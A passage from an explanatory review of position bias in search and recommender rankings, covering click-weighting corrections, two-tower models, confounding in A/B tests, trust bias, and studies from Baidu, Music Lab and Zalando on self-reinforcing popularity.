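Every design has to extend its results to items that did not move. In Google Drive, this means applying a curve estimated from about 6% of results to the other 94%. The position-based model justifies this, but if the model is wrong, the items that did not move may well have different position effects, because rankers tend to agree about the most obvious matches. None of the data covers items that no ranker displayed.

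Examination might depend on the request even if it does not depend on the items. Fang, Agarwal and Joachims (2019), in *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation*, argue that people looking for one particular web page are unlikely to read results in the same way as people exploring a subject. Suppose the two cases are equally common, and the examination rate at position 2, relative to position 1, is 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other. A single examination curve might use 0.5, which is wrong for both.

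Fang and colleagues replace p_k with p_k(x), where x describes the context, such as the length of the query, the number of candidates or the user's age. They train one neural network to predict examination from position and context, and another to predict the average relevance of the items in each interventional set, which is easier than predicting the relevance of every item. The method still works only if past rankers ordered items differently in each kind of context, or if the network generalizes correctly to contexts where they didn't.

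*Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* raises the further difficulty that a user's habits can affect both what they search for and how they examine the results, so the queries in a log are not independent of the way people read. Fang and colleagues' experiment on real searches included no user characteristics, and their simulations drew those characteristics at random. Their results therefore do not show how well the method would handle differences between individual users.

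### Other interfaces and kinds of reader

Thumbtack estimated position effects separately for several parts of its website. For instance, after contacting a professional, a visitor saw three more side by side in a smaller panel, where the curve from the main vertical list might not apply. In the main list, position 10 had a slight advantage because the page ended there. The curve could differ on a phone that shows fewer results at a time, or in a feed that never ends.

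*CITECHOICE* (2026) studied how document order affects which documents AI systems cite when they search the web. In ordinary use, the citation rate fell by 42.3 percentage points between the first and fifth positions. But replaying recorded searches with a document placed above its competitor raised the rate by only 7.9 points, and that result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a separate check on 56 pairs, swapping the order had an estimated effect of exactly zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.4 to +5.4 points.

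These comparisons used different documents and settings, so they cannot show exactly how much of the 42.3 points comes from position and how much from relevance. They suggest that a curve based on human clicks could be badly wrong for an AI reader, and that a plain comparison would not reveal the mistake.

### Later periods and larger changes

A position effect can change over time as the mix of users changes, even if the interface stays the same. Suppose a higher position adds 3 percentage points to the click rate among hurried users and 1 point among patient ones. The average effect is 2 points if half the users are hurried and 2.6 if 80% are. In *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*, Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025) set out conditions for transferring an effect from several known settings to a new one, and apply their method to hotel rankings.

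The company may not know who is hurried, but it might observe something related, such as how soon the trip begins. The method uses the known settings to learn how this substitute measure, or *proxy*, relates to the position effect. It then needs only the distribution of the proxy in the new setting, and no clicks from there at all. In matrix form:

effect in the new setting = P(y | E, x) × P(W | E, x)† × Q(W)

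E is the set of known settings, x the position, y the outcome and W the proxy. Q(W) is the proxy's distribution in the new setting, and the dagger marks a generalised matrix inverse. The first two terms come from the known settings. Recovering the effect generally requires the proxy to vary enough between those settings to distinguish all the hidden types of user.

The formula also assumes that each type of user responds to position in the same way everywhere. It is therefore suitable when the mix of users changes, as in a new country or season, but not when a redesigned page changes how hurried users read. A company would need clicks from the new page to account for that change.

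Larger changes to the ranking raise a similar problem. Most of the evidence from Google Drive came from items that moved one or two places, and Thumbtack deliberately swapped neighbouring items. Combining these small steps predicts the effect of moving one item a long way while the rest of the list stays much the same, but a new ranker may rearrange the whole list at once.

Demsyn-Jones suggests that visitors learn what to expect of a ranking from the results they see, and adjust their behaviour to match. People who trust the order may consider only the first few professionals, but may look at all of them if the order starts to seem random. If so, a full shuffle could understate the position effect in an ordinary list, and a test lasting a few weeks could miss an adjustment that takes months.

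## Training a recommender on corrected clicks

A company that has measured the position effect can correct for it in the clicks it uses to train its next ranking model. Friedberg and colleagues propose doing this at LinkedIn by discounting each click according to the position it came from. They argue that without this correction, a model underrates items that ranked low and other items that share their features. They did not train a corrected model, so their paper provides no evidence that the correction would improve LinkedIn's recommendations.

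### Weighting clicks by examination

*Inverse propensity weighting* divides each click by the estimated examination probability of its position, so that clicks from low positions count for more. Take again the two items with relevance 0.20, where users always examine position 1 and examine position 2 half the time. In 100 displays each, the item in position 1 gets 20 clicks and the item in position 2 gets ten. Weighting gives:

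position 1: 20 / 1.0 = 20

position 2: 10 / 0.5 = 20

Both items now have an estimated relevance of 20 / 100 = 0.20. The method does not need to work out which of the 90 displays without a click the user examined. The extra weight on the clicks makes up, on average, for the displays that users never looked at:

expected weighted click = (p_k × r) / p_k = r

This works only if the estimate of p_k is accurate. If the company estimated p₂ as 0.4 instead of 0.5, the item in position 2 would have a weighted relevance of 0.25, and the next model would rank it above an equally relevant item. Overestimating the effect of position, as LinkedIn probably did for People You May Know, therefore replaces a bias towards high positions with a bias towards low ones.

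Weighting also adds noise. An item with relevance 0.20 in a position that users examine 5% of the time gets about one click in 100 displays, and that click counts as 20. If the item gets two clicks by chance, its estimated relevance doubles to 0.40, and if it gets none, the estimate is zero. Engineers often cap the weights to limit this noise. With a cap of ten, the item's estimated relevance would average only 0.10, so the cap brings back some of the original bias. The method also can't estimate the relevance of items that the old ranker never displayed, because they have no clicks to weight.

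### Why a slope cannot serve as a weight

Friedberg and colleagues measured the position effect in percentage points per place, but inverse propensity weighting needs the ratio of examination probabilities. In the example, moving an item with relevance 0.20 from position 1 to position 2 lowers its click rate by 10 percentage points. An item with relevance 0.04 has a click rate of 0.02 in position 2. Adding 10 points would give 0.12, three times its true relevance, while dividing by the ratio, 0.5, gives the correct value of 0.04.

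To convert a slope into a ratio, an analyst needs the item's click rate and an assumption about the shape of the curve. LinkedIn's campaign A had a mean click rate of about 0.8% and an estimated gain of 0.07 points per place. One place below its average position, the click rate would be about 0.73%, or 91% of the mean. Ten places below, the answer depends on the assumed shape:

| Assumed shape | Click rate ten places below average | Weight relative to the average position |
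|---|---|---|
| Same loss in percentage points at each step | 0.10% | 8 |
| Same percentage loss at each step | 0.32% | 2.5 |

Both curves match the estimate for a single step, so that estimate can't be used to choose between weights of 8 and 2.5. Twelve places below the average, the straight line predicts a negative click rate, so it gives no sensible weight. Swaps and harvesting avoid the conversion because they estimate the ratios directly.

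### Two-tower models

Another approach estimates relevance and the position effect together while training the ranking model. A *two-tower model* has one part, or tower, that scores relevance from the features of the user and the item. The other tower scores the position, and sometimes the device or the item's size on the screen. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum into a click probability:

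P(click) = σ(θ_k + γ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ_k is the score for position k and γ is the relevance score. To rank items with the model, the company drops θ_k and sorts by γ. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) lists YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex among the companies that have used such models.

The scores are log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a click to the probability of no click. A click rate of 0.20 has log-odds of −1.39, and a click rate of 0.10 has log-odds of −2.20. If θ₁ is 0 and θ₂ is −0.81, the two items in the example correctly get the same relevance score, −1.39.

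Adding log-odds is almost the same as multiplying probabilities when clicks are rare, but not when they are common. For an item with relevance 0.80, the position-based model predicts a click rate of 0.40 in position 2, while the two-tower model with these scores predicts 0.64. A company that uses one model's examination curve in the other could therefore introduce an error even if the curve was accurate.

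Like the position-based model, the two-tower model cannot separate relevance from position if one item is always in position 1 and the other always in position 2. In the example, θ₂ = 0 and a relevance score of −2.20 for the second item would fit the log just as well. Statisticians say such a model is not *identifiable*.

An item that appears in both positions removes the ambiguity, because its relevance score has to be the same in each. Not every item has to move, since if one item links positions 1 and 2 and another links positions 2 and 3, all three positions are on a common scale. Past ranking tests can provide these links whenever the rankers put the same item in different positions.

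Hager and colleagues prove that similar items can also provide the link, provided that the relevance score changes smoothly with the features. If two items with nearly identical features appear in different positions, most of the difference in their clicks must come from position. The possible error depends on how far apart the features are and how quickly the score can change:

|Δ_k − Δ_k′| ≤ 2L × (distance between the items' features)

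Δ_k is how far off the score for position k could be, and L is the largest change in relevance score per unit of distance. If L is 0.5 and the items are 0.1 apart, the two errors differ by at most 0.1 on the log-odds scale.

Each extra feature makes it less likely that any two items are close together. Display information causes a similar difficulty, because five positions, three content types and two device types make 30 combinations, and the data must connect all of them.

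### When the old ranker used more information than the new model

Earlier studies had found that two-tower models performed worse when trained on the logs of better rankers. Hager and colleagues show that the logging policy does no harm if the model is identifiable and can represent users' behaviour correctly. Training adjusts θ_k until the prediction errors in position k average zero, with each error weighted by how often the logging policy put that item there. The weights do not matter if the model is correct, because it can make every error zero. Otherwise, it has to offset some errors against others, and the logging policy affects which ones.

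Omitting a feature can make a model wrong in this way. Suppose an item has relevance 0.30 for half of its users, who are keen, and 0.10 for the rest. The old ranker has a feature that identifies the keen users, and it puts the item in position 1 for them and position 2 for the others. With examination probabilities of 1 and 0.5, the click rates are 0.30 and 0.05. A new model without the feature cannot distinguish the two groups, so it attributes the whole sixfold gap to position. The true position effect is only twofold, so other items in position 2 will get three times as much credit as they should.

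Hager and colleagues simulated this problem using search data from Bing. The logging policy used all 136 features in the dataset, and the two-tower model used only the first 100. The model misestimated the position effect, and the error grew as fewer lists were randomly ordered. A small error remained even when every list was random, because the model was still missing information. The problem was just as severe when the policy deliberately put the most relevant items at the bottom.

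When the two-tower model matched the simulated users, the strongest logging policy did no harm. Models that used shared features recovered the true position effects even when the ranker never changed its order, but a model with a separate relevance score for every item needed items to swap positions. Each simulation used a million sessions and generated all the clicks with the same two-tower formula that the models fitted. The simulations confirm the theory but don't show how often real recommenders meet its conditions.

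Hager and colleagues suggest giving more weight to observations of an item in positions where the old ranker rarely put it, and less to those in its usual positions. This removed the extra error caused by the logging policy, but not the error caused by missing features. It didn't help when the ranker always put an item in the same position.

Measuring the position effect separately could help more directly. In the example with keen users, fixing p₂ at its true value of 0.5 gives weighted relevances of 0.30 and 0.10. Their average, 0.20, is the correct estimate for a model that cannot distinguish the groups. This is a good reason to estimate the position effect from swaps or a harvested ranking test and hold it fixed during training, instead of learning it from ordinary logs.

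### Training both arms of a test on one log

Past ranking tests provide the variation that two-tower models need, but pooling the data from both arms can cause confounding. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with simulations at the advertising company Criteo. The paper examines the choice of item rather than its position, but missing information causes confounding in the same way in both cases.

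Suppose half of a site's users are parents. An advertisement for toys gets clicks from 4% of parents and 1% of other users, an average of 2.5%. An advertisement for books gets clicks from 2.8% of everyone. The old ranker cannot identify parents, so its best choice is to show books to all users. The new ranker can identify them, so it shows toys to parents and books to the rest.

If the company trains both rankers on a shared log, the old ranker learns from toy advertisements that the new ranker showed only to parents. It overestimates the appeal of toys and starts showing them to everyone. Its own results then enter the log but do not correct the mistake. For every 100 users who see toys in the old arm and produce 2.5 clicks, 50 parents see them in the new arm and produce 2. The pooled click rate is (2.5 + 2) / 150 = 3.0%, still above the 2.8% for books, so the old ranker keeps showing toys.

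The test also becomes misleading. The old ranker gets a click rate of 2.5% instead of the 2.8% it could have achieved, while the new one gets 3.4%. The new ranker therefore appears to add 0.9 percentage points when its real advantage is 0.6.

Merkov and colleagues simulated the same situation with 400,000 observations, ten possible recommendations and two user features, one of which was available to only one arm. The arm without it performed worse throughout the test. Training each arm on its own log solved the problem but left each with less data. In a separate simulation, a company dropped a feature from its model and had a one-day loss, because the model was trained on the previous day's log, collected while the ranker still used that feature. Merkov and colleagues argue that separate models for clicks and sales can also confound each other if different teams give them different features.

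A company can in principle avoid this confounding, because its own software made every recommendation and could have recorded all the information it used. To train on pooled tests, the company can include every feature that any of the rankers used. Doing so may conflict with its reason for dropping a feature, and adding features also makes it harder to find similar items in different positions.

### Trust in the ranking

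At Thumbtack, visitors may have preferred the professionals near the top partly because they trusted the ranking. Researchers call this *trust bias*. Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* that weighting by attention alone does not correct for it, because trust affects the decision to click after a user has seen the item.

How much this matters depends on how trust affects clicks. Suppose that users examine position 1 twice as often as position 2, and that trust multiplies the click probability of every examined item in position 1 by 1.5. Any item then gets three times as many clicks in position 1 as in position 2. A swap experiment would measure this threefold effect, and weighting by it would correct for both attention and trust. An eye tracker would measure only the twofold difference in attention, so a correction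 based on it would be too small.

Now suppose trust adds 0.10 to the click probability of any item at the top, however relevant it is.

| Item | Click rate in position 1 | Click rate in position 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Relevance 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 6 |

Swapping these two items would give an average ratio of 0.45 / 0.125 = 3.6, but no single weight for position 2 can correct the scores of both items. With clicks in position 2 weighted by 3.6, the weaker item scores 0.09 if it was in position 2 and 0.15 if it was in position 1, so it keeps part of the advantage of having started at the top.

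Gong and colleagues train a model with a penalty for any information about position or trust that leaks into its relevance scores. They measured the results by nDCG, a score for ranking quality that gives the top positions the most weight and equals 1 for a perfect order. On a Yahoo dataset with simulated position and trust biases, their method scored 0.740, compared with 0.715 for an older method that corrects only for position. With position bias alone, its lead over the best alternative was much smaller, 0.756 against 0.751. Better rankings in this simulation did not depend on measuring attention accurately, since the method's estimates of examination still had an average error of 0.237 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.248 for the older method.

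### Items and users with different position effects

A single weight per position also fails if position matters more for some items than for others, as Goldman and Rao found for search advertisements. Suppose that moving from position 2 to position 1 raises one advertisement's click rate by 20% and another's by 40%. If both have a click rate of 0.20 in position 1, they get 0.167 and 0.143 in position 2. Multiplying both by an average weight of 1.3 gives 0.217 and 0.186. The first advertisement still scores 17% higher, although the two are equally good.

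An average weight can also be wrong for the users who make a particular search. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* simulated a million searches by ten groups of users with different habits. Weighting clicks by the true average examination probabilities raised nDCG for the top five results from 0.671 to 0.677. When those averages had to be estimated from clicks, as they would be at a company without experiments, weighting lowered the score to 0.659, below the uncorrected model's. A method that accounted for which groups made each search scored 0.700.

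That simulation assumed that everyone agrees on which results are relevant. But people want different things from a recommender, and each slate is made for one person, so an average examination curve may well suit recommenders less than it suits search.

### Using the wrong position weights

Knyazev, Bellini and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Position-Based Model*, tested what happens when the examination curve is wrong. Their work at Amazon Music is on *off-policy evaluation*, which uses old logs to predict how many clicks a new ranker would get. It uses the same kind of weight as training on corrected clicks, though it does not train a ranker. If a new ranker moves an item from a position that users examine half the time to one they always examine, each logged click on that item counts double.

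In the simulations, the true examination probability at position 10 was 0.29, and the incorrect curves included values of 0.37 and 0.23. The estimator based on the position-based model had the smallest error of any method when the curve was correct, but its error grew steadily as the curve moved further from the true one. Predicting clicks separately for each item in each position doesn't require a curve, but it is very noisy unless the old ranker often changed the order.

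Knyazev and colleagues developed a compromise that learns how far to rely on clicks from each position. It tends to favour positions where the effect of position is expected to be weak. In one test with an incorrect curve, its mean squared error was less than a sixth that of an earlier compromise method, even though they had tuned the earlier method using the right answer. Their method needs a rough idea of how wrong the curve might be. The uncertainty in an estimate from a past ranking test could supply this, provided it also allowed for bias in the instrument.

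They also gave each item its own examination curve while keeping the average curve the same. The position-based estimator then usually worked better with a curve that overstated examination at lower positions than with the correct average curve. The items that kept users' attention at lower positions also tended to be more relevant, so the ranker placed them higher and they had more influence on the result. Even a perfect estimate of the average position effect may therefore be the wrong one to use when correcting clicks.

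### Control functions

Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2026), in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank*, borrow a different technique from econometrics, which they first described in a 2025 preprint. It avoids estimating examination probabilities. A first model predicts each item's past position from its features:

position = m(features) + residual

The residual is the part of the position that the features do not explain. If the model predicted position 6 for an item that appeared in position 4, the residual is −2. A second model then predicts clicks from the features and from extra terms that multiply each feature's distance from its average by the residual. When the recommender ranks new items, it sets these extra terms to zero.

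Two-stage least squares also begins by predicting position, but it uses random assignment to find variation in position that is unrelated to relevance. Islam and colleagues have no experiment, so they rely on a result by the economist Arthur Lewbel that uses differences in how predictable positions are. For instance, a ranker may place new items less predictably than familiar ones.

The method requires the size of the residuals to vary with the features, which Islam and colleagues confirmed in three datasets. It also requires the features to be unrelated to unmeasured causes of clicks, and to any link between those causes and the residuals. They argue that the second requirement holds because the features existed before the ranker placed the items, and they extend this argument to an item's past click rate. But if the features don't capture an item's striking photograph, that photograph could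 have raised both past and current clicks. Past click rate would then be related to an unmeasured cause of clicks, even though the company recorded it before the ranker placed the item. A ranking test with random assignment does not have this weakness.

In simulations, the method performed well. The results below are nDCG for the top ten results, using a ranker built from decision trees.

| Dataset with simulated clicks | No correction | Control function | Trained on expert ratings |
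|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 0.786 | 0.801 | 0.817 |
| MSLR-WEB10K | 0.457 | 0.489 | 0.498 |
| Istella-S | 0.740 | 0.766 | 0.777 |

On the Yahoo dataset, the method closed about half of the gap to a model trained on expert ratings, and on the other two datasets it closed more than two-thirds. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that it may not fully separate relevance from position. If the second model learns some relevance through the extra terms, setting them to zero discards that information.

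### Results on Baidu's search data

Most of these gains come from simulations in which researchers chose how users would behave. Baidu, the Chinese search company, allowed a harder test by releasing more than 1.2 billion real search sessions from April 2022, with expert relevance ratings for about 7,000 queries. In Baidu's own comparison, four standard corrections did no better overall than ignoring position.

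In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with better-tuned models. They estimated how much clicks depended on position using three versions of harvesting and a statistical model, and all four methods showed a strong effect. Every correction they could test on click prediction improved it, but these corrections did not reliably improve the ranking.

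The table shows results for six language models trained from scratch. DCG adds up the expert ratings of the top ten results, giving more weight to those near the top. Results in random order score about 6.69.

| Training method | No correction | Inverse propensity weighting | Correction learned during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each result separately | 7.251 | 6.296 | 7.456 (two-tower) |
| Results in a list together | 8.478 | 7.450 | 7.802 (dual learning algorithm) |

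The two-tower model improved the ranking modestly, but inverse propensity weighting made it worse with either training method, and in one case worse than random. The *dual learning algorithm*, which estimates examination and relevance in turn, also did worse than no correction. Learning from whole lists mattered much more than correcting for position. In smaller models that reordered results using ready-made features, some corrections helped slightly and others hurt slightly. Hager and colleagues also report that BM25, an old formula that matches words in a query to those in a document, ranked results better than all their models trained on clicks.

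The corrections may have recovered what users wanted despite these results. The experts may have judged relevance differently from the people searching. The models also learned from the top ten results Baidu displayed, while the experts rated documents from as far down as the top 1,000, including many that were probably much less relevant.

The position effects could also be wrong. Hager and colleagues suspect that results changed position mainly because Baidu's ranker responded to information missing from the dataset, rather than through random assignment. Harvesting needs rankers that receive the same mix of requests, and nothing in these data guarantees that. All four estimates could share a bias, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

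Islam and colleagues got much better results from Baidu's real clicks. Their control function raised nDCG from 0.454 to 0.525 with decision trees, and from 0.415 to 0.553 with a neural network. An older correction also reached 0.532 with the neural network, though the same type of correction had brought only small improvements in the 2024 study. The studies used different models and measures, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the size of the gain depends on the set-up. Islam and colleagues also used expert ratings to choose their models' settings, which a company relying on clicks alone could not do. They tried choosing settings from corrected clicks only on simulated data, where most of the gains remained.

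*RewardRank* (2025) trains a ranker on whether a user clicked anything in a list, and reports a DCG of 8.42 for the top ten on Baidu's data. The best uncorrected model it tested scored 8.23, and the better of two models with inverse propensity weighting scored 7.88. The models differ in more than the correction, so the gap does not isolate the effect of weighting. The results do suggest that a company could gain more by changing what its model learns from a list than by adjusting individual clicks for position.

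### Testing a corrected model on live users

Baidu's clicks came from real people, but they were responding to Baidu's old rankings. None of these studies tested a corrected recommender on live users, so their gains are predictions about what would happen if a company adopted one.

A live A/B test would avoid several of the difficulties with Baidu's data. Both arms would fill the same positions, so the advantage of position 1 over position 2 would not by itself favour either ranker. The company could compare total clicks per user without knowing the position effect or asking experts to rate anything. The arms should use the same features and training method and differ only in the correction. The Criteo simulations imply that each ranker would also need to be trained on its own arm's log, or on a shared log containing all the information either ranker used.

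## Effects of the correction on self-reinforcing popularity

A live test lasting a few weeks could show whether a corrected ranker gets more clicks than an uncorrected one. The feedback loop runs for much longer, and the effects of an item's lucky start or of a mistake in the correction can last indefinitely.

### Two items over several rounds

The two items from the earlier example, A and B, both have relevance 0.20, and the two positions have examination probabilities of 1.0 and 0.5. A happens to start in the top position. In each round, the recommender shows both items to every user, trains on that round's clicks, and puts the item with the higher score on top.

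Without a correction, A gets twice as many clicks as B, so it stays on top in every later round. B would have to be more than twice as relevant as A to overtake it.

Chance can reverse the order while traffic is light. With 100 displays per round, A averages 20 clicks and B averages 10, but B gets more clicks in roughly one round in 40, and the advantage then passes to B. With 10,000 displays per round, a reversal is practically impossible, so the item that led when traffic grew keeps its lead.

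An accurate correction doubles the weight of B's clicks, which gives the items equal scores on average, and each spends about half its time on top. If the company's estimate of p₂ is wrong, the lower item overtakes the upper one when:

relevance of lower item / relevance of upper item > estimated p₂ / true p₂

| Estimate of p₂ | B's score in position 2 | Relevance B needs to overtake A | If they are equally relevant |
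|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no correction) | 0.10 | Over 2 times A's | A stays on top |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | Over 1.4 times A's | A stays on top |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.20 | Anything above A's | Chance decides |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | Over 0.6 times A's | They trade places every round |

An estimate of 0.7 reduces A's protection but does not remove it. Suppose B's true relevance is 0.26, 1.3 times A's. B scores 0.13 / 0.7 = 0.19, just below A's 0.20, so it never reaches the top. The slate gets 0.20 + 0.13 = 0.33 clicks per request, about 8% less than the 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36 it would get with B on top.

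With an estimate of 0.3, the same two items trade places every round, because the correction gives too much credit to whichever is ranked lower. The loss averages only 4%, but A now gets as much exposure as B despite being less relevant. A company that measured only how evenly it spread exposure would count this overcorrection as a success.

To rank two items correctly whenever one is at least 10% more relevant than the other, the company needs an estimate of p₂ between about 0.455 and 0.55. Correct ranking is harder when the items are further apart on the page. If small errors between neighbouring positions add up to 20% by position 10, as they could in a chain of swaps like Thumbtack's, an item there may need to be 1.2 times as relevant as the top item to overtake it. LinkedIn's estimate for campaign A is far less precise. Its confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16% per place, which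 compounds over ten places to a weight between 1.1 and 5.7.

A rough estimate can still help, because any value between 0.5 and 1.0 makes it easier for B to overtake A than it would be with no correction. Even a cautious correction therefore helps the items that their position has disadvantaged most.

### Music Lab

Sociologists showed how strongly early luck can affect a song's popularity in the Music Lab online experiments. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) invited 14,341 people to listen to any of 48 songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. A fifth of the participants couldn't see other people's choices. The rest each joined one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where every song started with no downloads and participants could see how many times earlier members of their world had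 downloaded each one.

In one experiment, the website arranged the songs in a grid, in a different random order for each participant. In the other, it listed them in a single column, and participants in the eight worlds saw the most downloaded songs first. The table uses figures for the original data from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012). The Gini coefficient measures inequality in downloads between songs, from 0 if all have equal downloads to 1 if a single song has nearly all of them.

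| | Random order | Most downloaded first |
|---|---|---|
| Gini, download counts hidden | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gini, download counts visible (average of eight worlds) | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Average gap in a song's market share between two groups, counts hidden | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Average gap between two worlds, counts visible | 0.8 points | 1.27 points |

The average song's market share was 2.1%, so a gap of 1.27 percentage points between worlds is large. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

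Inequality rose in the random-order experiment even though no song had a lasting position advantage. Correcting for position would not have prevented this. If people click on a song because it has many downloads, they do so wherever a swap experiment places it, and the position-based model counts the extra clicks as relevance.

Sorting by downloads coincided with much greater inequality, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of position. The layout also changed from a grid to a column, and the share of female participants rose from 36% to 74%. More importantly, no participants saw a sorted list without download counts. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) points out that position and social influence were therefore confounded.

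Krumme and colleagues separated relevance from attention with a model fitted to the data. Even in random order, participants were more likely to try songs at the top of the column, and the very last song, than those in the middle. Download counts influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. When the researchers extended the sorted experiment to 100,000 listens in simulation, the gap in market share between worlds remained at 0.83 points, so more data would not have corrected the early luck. Without social influence, the gap fell to 0.005 points.

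A lead can also begin with false information. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports an experiment with 12,207 participants in which the researchers inverted the songs' displayed popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

### Order without visible counts

Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, tested the effect of order alone. They asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to recommend the interesting stories from a list of science stories. Participants could not see each other's votes. Some saw the stories in random order, which gave a measure of each story's appeal, and others saw them ordered by votes so far. Stories at the top received about five times as much attention as those lower down.

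Sorting stories by votes was enough to give early leaders a self-reinforcing lead. After about 50 participants, the order had almost stopped changing. When the researchers repeated the procedure with new participants, votes for the most appealing quarter of stories had no statistically detectable correlation with those in the first run. A position correction addresses this kind of loop because the early leaders had gained votes from their position rather than their appeal.

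Lerman and Hogg also tried putting the story with the most recent vote on top. A story stayed there only until another received a vote, so positions kept changing. Votes followed appeal more closely and varied less between runs than when stories were sorted by number of votes, but participants saw fewer of the best stories near the top.

*Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (Hogg and Lerman, 2014) reports a companion experiment that also displayed vote counts. After accounting for position and content, Hogg and Lerman found that visible counts affected a story's popularity about half as much as position and content did. Participants recommended 66% of the stories they opened when counts were visible and 50% when counts were hidden. Hogg and Lerman conclude that the counts both directed people's attention and changed their opinions. Music Lab found no such effect on opinions, so the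 influence of a visible count may depend on the setting.

In *Taming the unpredictability of cultural markets with social influence* (2017), Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues varied the order of stories and the display of ratings separately. They concluded that the unpredictability of success depends largely on how a site ranks its items, and is not inherent to social influence. *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (2014) reached a similar conclusion from simulations of Music Lab, in which ranking by downloads could turn average songs into hits, while ranking by each song's estimated performance was much less likely to do so.

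These experiments suggest that a position correction could substantially reduce the role of luck. But in all of them, everyone saw the same small collection, and popularity built up over one short period. A personalised recommender shows each user a different slate, so an item can stay near the bottom for one group of users and do well with another.

### Zalando's live test

Zalando, an online fashion retailer, tested a position correction on its customers. In *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias*, Dzhoha, Kurennoy and colleagues (2024) argue that such a correction may be worthwhile even if it does not noticeably improve relevance, because it spreads attention across more of the catalogue.

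The researchers turned the company's existing ranker into a two-tower model by adding a branch that scored position. They trained it on 250 million browsing and search sessions involving 71 million customers in 25 markets.

A penalty on large position scores limited the share of clicks that the new branch could explain. The table compares the existing ranker with corrected models and two simple ways of ordering products. Popularity is the average number of recent interactions with the top six products. Ranking quality is nDCG for the top six, weighted to account for position.

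| Ranking method | Change in popularity | Change in ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| Correction, penalty 0.001 | −4.34% | +0.16% |
| Correction, penalty 0.0001 | −8.66% | −1.43% |
| Correction, penalty 0.00001 | −14.68% | −2.70% |
| Random order | −48.19% | −27.11% |
| Most popular first | +129.10% | −14.78% |

The gain of 0.16% was not statistically significant. As the penalty weakened, the model recommended less popular products, but ranking quality fell. We would expect this if the branch began to attribute some relevance to position, much as an estimate of 0.3 does in the two-item example. A reduction in popularity alone does not show that a correction is better, since random order reduces popularity the most.

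The offline results don't establish how strong the correction should be. Zalando used clicks to estimate the examination curve in its quality measure, and the new branch also learned from ordinary logs, so neither is an independent check on the other.

Dzhoha and colleagues then ran the model with the strongest penalty in an A/B test for several weeks, with equal traffic in each arm. The average popularity of the top six products fell by 5.7%, and that of the top 84 fell by 2.9%. The number of products that accounted for the first 10% of all interactions rose by 3.1%, but the number that accounted for 90% rose by only 0.5%.

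When Zalando showed customers less popular products, the test found no statistically significant change in customer engagement or financial results, which is encouraging. The paper interprets this as spreading attention "without any degradation", but it does not publish confidence intervals for these measures, so a small loss or gain remains possible.

The paper provides less evidence about the feedback loop itself. A ranker that puts less popular products higher will immediately spread clicks more evenly, even if it never trains on those clicks. To find out whether the effect grows, fades or stabilises, Zalando would need to follow both arms of the test through many rounds of training, with each arm trained on its own log. The paper does not report such a comparison.

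After adopting the model for everyone, the company did compare the overall distribution of interactions before and after. Dzhoha and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the products' popularity, in which a higher rate λ means that interactions fall off faster from the most popular product to the least. They define the skew caused by the loop as:

skew = (λ′ − λ) / λ

where λ′ is the rate with position bias and λ is the rate without it. They report a 2.5% reduction in skew after the launch. They caution that the comparison is not rigorous, since traffic, customers' behaviour and the range of products also changed from day to day.

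### How often researchers test corrections outside simulation

Few live tests of this kind exist. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, searched for studies that tried to reduce bias in a feedback loop and tested the method on live users or through repeated rounds of simulation. Of 347 papers, 24 qualified, including two that did not concern recommenders. They classified 14 of the 24 as using only simulation, seven as using only live A/B tests, and three as using both.

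Only three of the ten studies with a live test reported any measure of fairness, such as how evenly the system spread exposure across items. The other seven, including one that tested a position correction in an app store, reported only performance measures such as click rates. A company could therefore have weakened a popularity loop without measuring the change, or improved its click rate while leaving the loop intact.

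The search missed some relevant work, including Zalando's study, which appeared in workshop proceedings outside the main databases. But a broader search would probably not change the overall conclusion. Stoecker and colleagues cite an earlier survey of popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies used only fixed datasets and never updated the model. They also cite simulations in which a method worked at first but failed after many rounds of retraining, so a good result from a single round is weak evidence that the improvement will last.

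### Simulated loops with no position effect

Simulations can run for many rounds, but their results depend on how the simulated users make choices. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) started from the purchase records of 2,191 Amazon customers, covering 1,561 product categories, and simulated two years of purchases, retraining each recommender every month.

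For each purchase, a simulated customer either followed the recommender or chose independently. The researchers varied the probability of following it, called the adoption rate, from 0 to 1. When following the recommender, customers picked from a list of 20 items, with probabilities proportional to the recommender's scores. When choosing independently, they picked from a mixture of generally popular items, their own past favourites and random unfamiliar items.

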